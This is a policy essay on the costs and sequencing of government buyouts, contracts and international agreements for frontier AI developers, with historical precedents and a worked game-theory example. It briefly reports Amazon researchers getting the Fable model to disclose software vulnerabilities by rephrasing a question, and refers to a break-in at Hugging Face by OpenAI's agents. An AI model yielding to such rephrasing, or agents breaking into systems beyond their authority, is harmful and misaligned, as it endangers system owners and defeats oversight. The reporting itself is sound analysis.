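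Anthropic's valuation depends on which shares it includes. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, values the company at $1.5 trillion at the offering price of $83 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, values it at $1.3 trillion after the price had risen to $97, which implies only about 13 billion.

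Staff options and share awards account for about 2.8 billion shares of the difference, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). A government that bought the whole company would have to settle those claims, so the larger share count gives a better estimate of the cost. If December's $1.4 trillion figure leaves them out, the cost is closer to $1.9 trillion.

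A government that bought Anthropic at full price because it wanted to slow down would also be paying for the chance that the company wins the race, and would then give up much of that chance. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that Anthropic will be worth $8 trillion, a 50% chance that it will be worth $1.2 trillion, and a 40% chance that it will be worth nothing. The average is $1.4 trillion, and $800 billion of that comes from the first possibility, which probably requires Anthropic to win the race.

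Buying half of Anthropic wouldn't give the government control either, because the founders could still outvote it with their special share. A court would find it hard to value that share, since it gives the founders a good deal of control but no income.

Much of the buyout money would at least go to good causes. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, held an interest in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), and OpenAI's valuation has risen a lot since. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about $19.9 billion each, and Fore reports that they have pledged to give away 80% of it. That might soften the objection that a buyout would reward the people who created the danger, but the buyout would cost just as much.

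### Cheaper than buying

**The government could hire the companies, as the Manhattan Project hired DuPont.** Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*) and $1.7 billion on employees in one quarter (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). At those rates, the two costs total about $26 billion a year, slightly more than NASA's budget and less than 2% of the price of buying the company.

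But shareholders would want a very large extra fee if the contract stopped Anthropic from selling its best models. If the contract allowed those sales, Anthropic would gain a customer but keep racing as before.

**It could cap what owners earn.** OpenAI's first outside investors accepted a cap in 2019. If Anthropic's owners could never receive more than $2.8 trillion in total, twice the current value, their shares would be worth $880 billion under the same three possibilities (a 10% chance of $2.8 trillion plus a 50% chance of $1.2 trillion). The government would have to offer them about $520 billion to make them willing to switch.

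That is still a huge sum, but it buys the part of the return that most rewards winning outright. It's probably better value than buying the whole company if the aim is to reduce racing. It would do nothing about managers who want to win for other reasons, and owners would still hurry to reach the cap.

**The government could buy a licence to the model weights.** The company would keep its own copy and its business. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a custom model, so a licence might cost a thousandth as much as a takeover. The government might also be able to force a company to grant a licence. Federal law lets it use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can claim payment afterwards. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can also be property, so developers would probably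 have a similar claim to payment for their weights.

A licensed model would let an international laboratory start at the frontier instead of spending years catching up. But the model would be out of date within months, and a licence alone would add another developer to the race without requiring any company to slow down.

### Buying a company that has failed

A bankrupt company's creditors get paid before its shareholders, who usually receive nothing. The cheapest developer to nationalise would therefore be one that had run out of money. The United States took over bankrupt railways in the 1970s, when it created Conrail.

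Penn Central, the biggest railway in the north-east, went bankrupt in June 1970, and several neighbouring railways also failed. Factories and power stations couldn't operate without the trains, so Congress passed a law to set up Conrail, and President Nixon signed it in January 1974. Conrail took over six bankrupt railways in April 1976.

The old owners complained that the government was taking their property for too little. The Supreme Court let the plan go ahead in 1974 because the owners could sue for any shortfall. They did sue, and in 1980 the government agreed to pay Penn Central's estate $2.1 billion.

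Conrail lost about $1 million a day in its early years. It made its first annual profit in 1981, after Congress gave railways more freedom to set prices. Congress then let Conrail hand over its commuter trains and close unprofitable lines more easily. Conrail's workforce shrank from nearly 100,000 to under 40,000 over its first decade.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Federal spending on Conrail, including payments to the old owners | About $7 billion |
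| Sale of the government's 85% stake to the public, March 1987 | $1.65 billion |
| Cash that Conrail paid the Treasury at the sale | $0.3 billion |
| Share of the spending recovered | About 28% |
| Price two other railways agreed to pay for Conrail in 1997 | About $10 billion |

After adjusting for inflation, the government recovered a smaller share of its spending, because it spent most of the money years before the sale. But it hadn't bought the railways to make a profit, and it did keep the trains running. The main costs were covering the losses and settling with the old owners, and the large gains came after the government had sold.

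OpenAI is nowhere near bankruptcy, but it burns cash much faster than Conrail did. Conrail lost about $1 million a day in the late 1970s, or about $5 million in today's dollars. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, which is $123 million a day.

The bigger difference is that a railway's track stays in place, while a failed AI developer could lose its best researchers to competitors within weeks. Conrail ran its first train nearly six years after Penn Central went bankrupt. With an AI developer, the government would have to act faster, more as it did with the insurer AIG in September 2008, when it arranged an $85 billion loan within days and took a 79.9% stake in the company.

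AIG's old shareholders sued. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because they would have lost everything without the loan. An appeals court later rejected their claim on other grounds.

A rescue could still make the race worse. The developer that fails will probably be a laggard, and if the government keeps it running with public money, the leader will still face a competitor that would otherwise have dropped out. In the race model, the government would do better to shut down the failed company's frontier research or merge it into the leader's.

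### Who would take on the bills

OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and a cash burn of $45 billion, which implies spending of roughly $80 billion. The burn is about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), and the company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. The Financial Times figure that Dina cites is higher, at $13.5 billion, probably because it includes pay in shares.

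In July, OpenAI projected that it would spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That averages $171 billion a year. OpenAI expected to use up only $278 billion of cash over the period, partly because its revenue would grow and partners finance much of the construction.

Anthropic's finances are healthier. Mowshowitz calculates that before its stock-market listing it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. But according to Kahn, it has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips. At the rate of its latest quarter, $475 billion is about seven years of revenue.

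Anthropic owes much of that money no matter how little it uses the computers, while many of its customers can leave with little notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote in its filing. The contracts themselves give Anthropic an incentive to race, because a company with fixed bills this large can't afford to let its sales stall for long.

Some arrangements are more flexible. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. In June Augment Pulse described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, would cover part of the loss if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected. Lenders to a chip-leasing company like this would care a great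 deal about a pause, even though they own no shares in Anthropic.

If the government bought a developer's shares, the company would keep these contracts, and taxpayers would in practice guarantee them. The share price already reflects the bills, so the buyer wouldn't pay for them twice. But the price also reflects the sales that investors expect to cover the bills, and a government that slowed the company down might lose those sales and have to pay the shortfall.

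A joint project could instead take only the weights and the researchers. The old company would then keep the contracts without the income to pay for them, and would probably go bankrupt. American bankruptcy law lets a company abandon contracts like these, leaving its suppliers as creditors for their losses. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX would bear most of those losses. They would fight the plan hard, and two of them are frontier developers whose cooperation any slowdown would need.

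A joint project would waste the least by taking over the contracts and using the computers. During a pause, chips that were going to train the next model could serve customers, test existing models or run safety research. A project following Forethought's Intelsat design would need all the computing it could get for its larger training runs, so the contracts would help it. They would be a burden mainly if a project planned to stop altogether.

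COMSAT raised its money from private shareholders in 1964, and a joint AI project could raise some of its capital the same way. But they would expect a return, and if the project had to sell more shares every year, it would have the same reason to hurry as OpenAI does now.

### Investors who expect a takeover

In theory, a takeover at market value shouldn't deter investors, because they would get what their shares were worth. They have more reason to fear that officials would buy just before the price rose. Developers keep their strongest models private for months, so officials who have seen one might know before the market does that a company is about to become far more valuable.

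In the earlier example, suppose Anthropic is on its way to being worth $8 trillion, and there is an even chance that the government buys it while the market still values it at $2.8 trillion. That possibility would reduce Anthropic's value today by $260 billion (10% × 50% × $5.2 trillion), or about 19%. Anthropic would then have to sell nearly a quarter more shares to raise the same amount. Strict regulation should worry investors even more, since they might get no compensation for it.

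Less investment would slow the race, which some supporters of a takeover would welcome. But companies expecting a takeover would also know that they had a limited time to get ahead before the government stepped in, and some would use it to go faster. A government that announced a takeover several years in advance could drive away investment and still have companies racing faster.

The best recent test is the June order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, reportedly prompted it. According to media reports cited by Fortune, Amazon's researchers found that they could get the Fable model to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and they took this to the White House.

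Anthropic's share offering still broke the record five months later, so one temporary restriction evidently didn't frighten investors much. The offering is weaker evidence about outright nationalisation, which most of them probably consider very unlikely.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 matters more for now. Investors worried about spending, debt, regulation and whether growth would turn into profit, according to *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but had to accept $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). In December it was still looking for the rest of the $20 billion it wanted. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to go public at a lower valuation.

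If both companies lost half their value, a government would save about $1.3 trillion on buying them. But private investors would be less willing to cover OpenAI's losses, and OpenAI can't easily borrow instead because it has no rating from the major credit agencies. The government would have to find the $40 billion for 2027 itself. That is much less than it would save on the purchase, so a crash would make a takeover cheaper overall. The crash would also make the takeover look like a bailout, which voters disliked in 2008.

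A developer that is short of money may also become more reckless while it is still private, because its shareholders have little left to lose if a hasty release goes wrong and a lot to gain if it goes well.

### Pay, passports and clearances

If a government buys a company, the employees can still leave. Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold shares and options worth about $232 billion at the offering price, an average of $44 million each. At least 400 early employees have $100 million or more, so most staff have much less than the average. In one quarter of 2026, the company spent about $107,000 a month per worker, according to Kabir.

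Most American civil servants cannot earn a salary above about $200,000 a year, an amount Anthropic spends on an average employee in under two months. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Government contractors can pay more. The companies and universities that run America's national laboratories set their own salaries, although the government generally reimburses no more than about $650,000 a year per person.

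The obstacle is more political than financial. A project that matched Anthropic's spending per researcher would need about $1.3 billion a year for 1,000 researchers, compared with the roughly $19 billion Anthropic spends on research computing. But it would pay each researcher about three times the US president's salary.

Unvested shares, which employees normally receive only if they stay, are a bigger problem. EconoTimes counts about 1.03 billion of them, worth $85 billion at $83 each, or about $16 million per employee. A public project that cancelled these share awards would have to replace them or lose a lot of people. Federal law also forbids officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so someone who joined the government from Anthropic would usually have to sell their shares or get a waiver.

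On the other hand, the listing has made leaving easier. Staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. An engineer with $20 million can afford to work for a government salary. According to Fore, Anthropic has also tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. Such people should be more open than most to joining a public project.

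A requirement of American citizenship would rule out many of the frontier developers' researchers. The developers don't appear to publish how many are citizens, so the evidence is indirect. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, only 37% had taken their first degree in the United States, and 38% had taken it in China. Many of those who took their first degree abroad will have become citizens since. But people on temporary visas have earned about 60% of recent American doctorates in computer science.

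Only American citizens can get a full US security clearance. Officials can give a foreigner limited access in rare cases, but not to top secret information. Citizens with close relatives or money abroad can face long delays, and even an ordinary top secret clearance took about eight months in 2025. A classified US project would therefore lose some of its best people at the start and leave many others waiting.

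The government could change these rules. The Manhattan Project relied on foreign-born scientists, including Enrico Fermi, who was officially an enemy alien when the United States entered the war. A president could make similar exceptions today, but officials worried about Chinese spies would be reluctant to make them for Chinese researchers. An international project could clear citizens of all its member states, which would let British and Canadian researchers join but still exclude most of the Chinese researchers.

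### Who has actually moved

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Several people had already done so. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the developers were "gambling with our lives," as Semafor reported. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. These departures attracted a lot of attention, but they involved only a handful of people from a workforce of thousands. People willing to quit in protest may also not want to build advanced AI for a government.

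Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, offers work that such people might want. It started in June 2025 to develop AI that would be safe by design. It had more than a dozen researchers and about $30 million, which was less than the average Anthropic employee's shareholding.

Government institutes have done better. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Its senior people include Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research. They moved to much lower pay, which shows public employers can attract excellent people. But the jobs were in testing and research, and nobody had to give up frontier work to join a rival that was years behind.

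Signing a statement such as *Pacing the Frontier* is much easier than changing jobs. Even a threat to leave is weak evidence that someone would do it. Hardly any of the OpenAI staff who threatened to join Microsoft in 2023 had to follow through, so nobody knows how many would have.

When researchers have moved in large numbers, they have mostly gone to other companies. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the other way round. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably helped, but it also offered shares and the chance to work on frontier AI. That summer Meta hired a number of leading researchers with offers that reportedly reached $100 million or more. Most of Inflection's staff went to Microsoft together in 2024.

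This suggests that a public project would recruit slowly if it started from nothing and relied on its mission alone to attract people. It would probably keep many more staff if it took over a working company, or hired one under contract, and left its teams, computers and share awards largely unchanged. That favours a contract like DuPont's over a new government laboratory, but it also means using public money to pay some of the richest employees in the world.

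## In what order the change could be made

Contracting with an existing developer keeps its staff together, but the effect on the race depends on when governments restrict other developers. If the contract comes two years before the restrictions, the leader gets richer while its rivals have two more years to catch up. If the restrictions come first, companies have to stop before there is a joint project for them to join.

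### The proposed sequences

Forethought would start its Intelsat for AGI with a small coalition of democracies that doesn't include the United States. The coalition would then make a deal with the United States, and together they would invite all other countries. Small groups agree faster, and allies can threaten more if they bargain together. Besides withholding chipmaking equipment, they could close their markets to American AI or ban their citizens from working on American projects.

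The resulting treaty would be an interim agreement, like Intelsat's first. Members would accept its limit on outside training when they joined, so the limit could apply before the joint developer had trained anything. The deal with Washington is the step most likely to fail. Forethought thinks American leaders would be more willing to agree if they expected an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't expect one. If the talks fail, the coalition can disband with little loss, unless it has already begun building its own AI to improve its bargaining position.

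*A Narrow Path* puts the restrictions first, in three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately adopt laws and set up institutions that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep those controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret projects.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Researchers develop the science needed to build advanced AI that people can control.

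National bans come before the institutions that would hold countries to them, so the first country to pass a ban would be relying on other countries' good intentions.

Barnett and Scher avoid this by separating the ability to stop from the decision to stop. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI work on demand. They would use it later if they agreed that they had to. This is an easier first step, because a government that doubts the danger can still want the option. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that advances in AI could make their proposed treaty less effective if governments delay, though they believe it would work technically if governments adopted it today.

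The most detailed timetable comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, sets out the steps:

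1. In the late 2020s, the US president proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts.
2. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready.
3. From the early 2030s, existing companies train new models under a shared ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
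4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at roughly the level of the best human minds and set those AIs to work on safety, inside data centres designed to contain them.
5. Around 2040, if they have good reason to trust the AIs, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

Plan A relies on the ceiling to slow companies down, and needs no merger, buyout or other change in ownership. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's description of "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely."

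According to Astral Codex Ten, China might accept an enforced tie partly because it is behind and a tie would improve its position. That also gives the United States a reason to refuse. The timetable can't be extended much, because agreements between rivals tend to collapse. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years before the United States left it.

Hidden chips set another limit. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country training AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If China had a tenth of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents that existed at the start of 2026, the hidden 1.5% would be equivalent to 22,500 H100s, which could train a model like Grok 4 in a little under two years. By 2029 the hidden stock could be much larger, and better algorithms would let the same chips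 train more capable models. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

One person who worked on the scenario would rather heavily restrict the supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue, which might gain 15 to 30 years. There would be fewer chips to hide, but companies and governments would have to give up most of the economic growth they would get for cooperating under Plan A.

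### Merging after a warning sign

Companies could also agree now to merge later if a specified event showed that the danger had arrived. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival close to AGI was a one-sided version of such an agreement. In a mutual version, the leading developers would settle the terms in advance, including how to value each company, and governments would approve them. The merger would happen if, say, an AI carried out most of a developer's research without human help.

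An agreement to merge if a particular event happens requires very little of companies today, which makes it easier to sign. People who disagree about the danger can also accept it, since a company that thinks the event will never happen expects to lose nothing by promising.

The weakness is that it would be hard to establish that the event has happened. The evidence would be inside the company, and the leader would have the strongest motive to dispute it. A vague trigger would cause long arguments, since some people would already count the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as sufficient warning. A precise trigger might miss the danger that appears. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could make the judgement more credible, but they would need the authority to declare the event over the company's objections.

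Even a quick declaration could come too late. If automated research doubled a developer's pace, three months of legal work would give it time to make what used to be six months of progress. The companies would therefore need to stop training immediately and merge afterwards.

### Speeding up before the deadline

Companies that expect a government takeover may hurry to get ahead before it happens. If the government pays market value on the day of the takeover, they have another reason to hurry, because every advance before then raises the price. A company that expects a training cap has a similar reason to finish its largest run before the cap takes effect.

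Nuclear powers have rushed to test weapons before a pause in testing began. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests from 31 October. The United States then carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline.

One way to discourage a rush during negotiations is to count activity from before the agreement is signed. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, signed in September 1987, based its limits on consumption in 1986, so a country couldn't get a larger allowance by using more of the chemicals during the talks. An AI agreement could similarly cover every model trained since the day talks began. A developer that rushed out a huge model in that period would have to shelve it or hand it to the joint project.

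This works less well for AI than for chemicals. Inspectors would have to reconstruct old training runs from the companies' own records. A developer could also have used the model for months to improve its algorithms, and it would keep those improvements after shelving the model. If the model already had paying customers, its owners would probably demand compensation for losing it.

### Losing by joining first

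A conditional commitment removes the risk of stopping alone, because a signatory doesn't have to stop until enough others have signed. The hard part is choosing how many signatories are enough.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States and China, have not, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. Requiring every party to join gives each one a veto. If eight AI developers each had an independent 80% chance of signing an agreement, the chance that all eight would sign would be 17%.

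The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used a lower threshold. It could take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including rich countries responsible for 55% of all rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, the biggest emitter among the rich countries. A similar rule for AI could bind most developers but leave the leading one free to race.

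A compromise is to tighten the limits as more developers join. Two American companies could accept modest precautions straight away and stricter ones once Chinese developers signed. The modest precautions would reduce the danger only a little, because they would have to be weak enough that Chinese developers couldn't overtake the two companies.

Conditional commitments can also make companies speed up. Until the last signature arrives, everyone has an unknown deadline and no obligation to slow down.

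### One more competitor before there are fewer

A joint developer needs staff, chips and a first model before it can replace the existing companies. Until it has all three, those companies are still racing, and the joint developer may be racing them too, as in the first three steps of Belfield's partnership.

An early cap on training outside the project would prevent the overlap. But a cap holds back the leader first, while those behind can keep improving until they reach it. In the earlier race example, a lead of 0.05 and an enmity of 0.5 gave a safety level of 0.1. If the cap lets the rival catch up and the agreement then collapses, the lead and the safety level are both zero. A failed cap could therefore leave the race more dangerous than before. Plan A has the same weakness, because it deliberately brings the United States and China to the same level.

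Governments could reduce the danger by having the project hire the leading developer at the start, so that no new competitor appears. But the leader would then be harder to replace if it proved careless, and the other developers would suspect that the cap was meant to protect it.

### A worked example

This hypothetical example has three companies and two governments. Ames and Birch are American, and Ames is slightly ahead. Chen is Chinese and further behind. Whoever builds AGI first will earn $2 trillion, but there is a 20% chance that the AI causes a disaster and nobody earns anything. Ames has a 50% chance of being first, Birch 35% and Chen 15%.

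The companies consider a one-year pause in training, with inspections. If all three stop, the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 5%. The laggards also catch up a little, so the chances of being first become 40%, 35% and 25%. If only some companies stop, the chance of disaster stays at 20% and those that continue pull ahead. Each company's entry in the table is its chance of being first, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster and by the prize. Each government's entry is the chance that one of its own companies wins safely.

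| | Nobody stops | Only Ames stops | Ames and Birch stop | All three stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chances of being first (Ames, Birch, Chen) | 50%, 35%, 15% | 10%, 60%, 30% | 15%, 10%, 75% | 40%, 35%, 25% |
| Ames | $800 billion | $160 billion | $240 billion | $760 billion |
| Birch | $560 billion | $960 billion | $160 billion | $665 billion |
| Chen | $240 billion | $480 billion | $1,200 billion | $475 billion |
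| US government | 68% | 56% | 20% | 71% |
| Chinese government | 12% | 24% | 60% | 24% |

Ames would lose $640 billion by stopping alone. If both American companies stopped without Chen, Chen would gain $960 billion by staying out. A commitment that takes effect only when all three have signed prevents both outcomes. Chen then has a reason to sign, because it would get $475 billion if it signs and $240 billion if it doesn't.

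Ames loses $40 billion even when everyone stops, because it gives up part of its lead. Birch gains $105 billion and could pay Ames $50 billion of it, which would leave both better off. Ames might also sign without payment if it expected a disaster to destroy its existing business. It would gain from signing if that business were worth more than about $270 billion.

| Step | What each party gains or loses | Can they reverse it? |
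|---|---|---|
| 1. Ames signs | Ames gains some goodwill and has no duty to stop. Nobody else's position changes. | **Yes.** Ames can withdraw. |
| 2. Washington gives antitrust protection and approves the payment, and Birch signs | The American companies can plan together. Washington takes political criticism for helping them. | **Yes**, until the commitment takes effect. |
| 3. Both governments count chips and admit inspectors | Each government learns what the other has. All three companies risk their secrets. | **Partly.** Governments can expel inspectors but can't take back what they learned. |
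| 4. Chen signs, and all three stop | Ames loses $40 billion and receives $50 billion. Birch keeps $55 billion of its gain, and Chen gains $235 billion. Both governments improve their chances. | **Partly.** Training can restart, but Ames can't recover its lead. |
| 5. After a year, the governments open a joint developer and the companies share their models | The race between the three ends. The companies give up their independence and would want payment for it. | **No.** Nobody can unshare the models and methods. |

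Chen signs last and gains the most, so it can ask for a larger payment. Ames and Birch gain only $65 billion between them and would withdraw if Chen demanded more than that. They may also train as fast as they can between steps 1 and 4, so the commitment should cover models trained since step 1.

Washington's decision on a pause depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. A pause that cut the risk of disaster only to 10% would leave the chance of a safe American win at 67.5%, slightly below where it started. An official who thinks the risk is small will see mainly that the pause helps China catch up. The order in which the parties sign can't settle disagreement about the size of the risk.

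The companies could stop after step 4 and stay independent, as in Plan A. Governments would do well to delay step 5 until inspections have worked for a while, because it's the only step they can't even partly undo.

### The openings in late 2026

Three diplomatic efforts in November 2026 could lead to the early steps of such a sequence, but none includes a limit on training or a joint developer.

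Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
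- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The Compact would therefore create shared principles and perhaps a common way to test models. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, but the group includes the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both.

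Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This avoids the disadvantages of going first, but a stalled Compact could delay British rules.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should also agree on how to verify risks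 (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

So far this is a request. A secretary-general can't bind member states, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to carry it through. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where every country can discuss AI governance. The panel could help governments agree on what counts as a warning sign, but neither body can order a developer to stop.

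The Paris Call, which President Macron hosted on 9 November, has gone furthest, because companies signed it as well as governments. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use." That includes private use of models for research, which rules about releases tend not to cover. But developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate," and the Call sets no common threshold at which they must shut a model down.

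Six countries signed the Paris Call on the first day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The companies that signed include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. SpaceX and all Chinese developers are also missing from the published lists.

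Meta's absence fits its leadership's position. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) lists the heads of Meta and Nvidia among those who want to press ahead at full speed. Google's absence is more surprising, since Hassabis himself has proposed compulsory testing. Only two of the five main American developers have signed, so the Call would not be in force if it had required all five to sign first.
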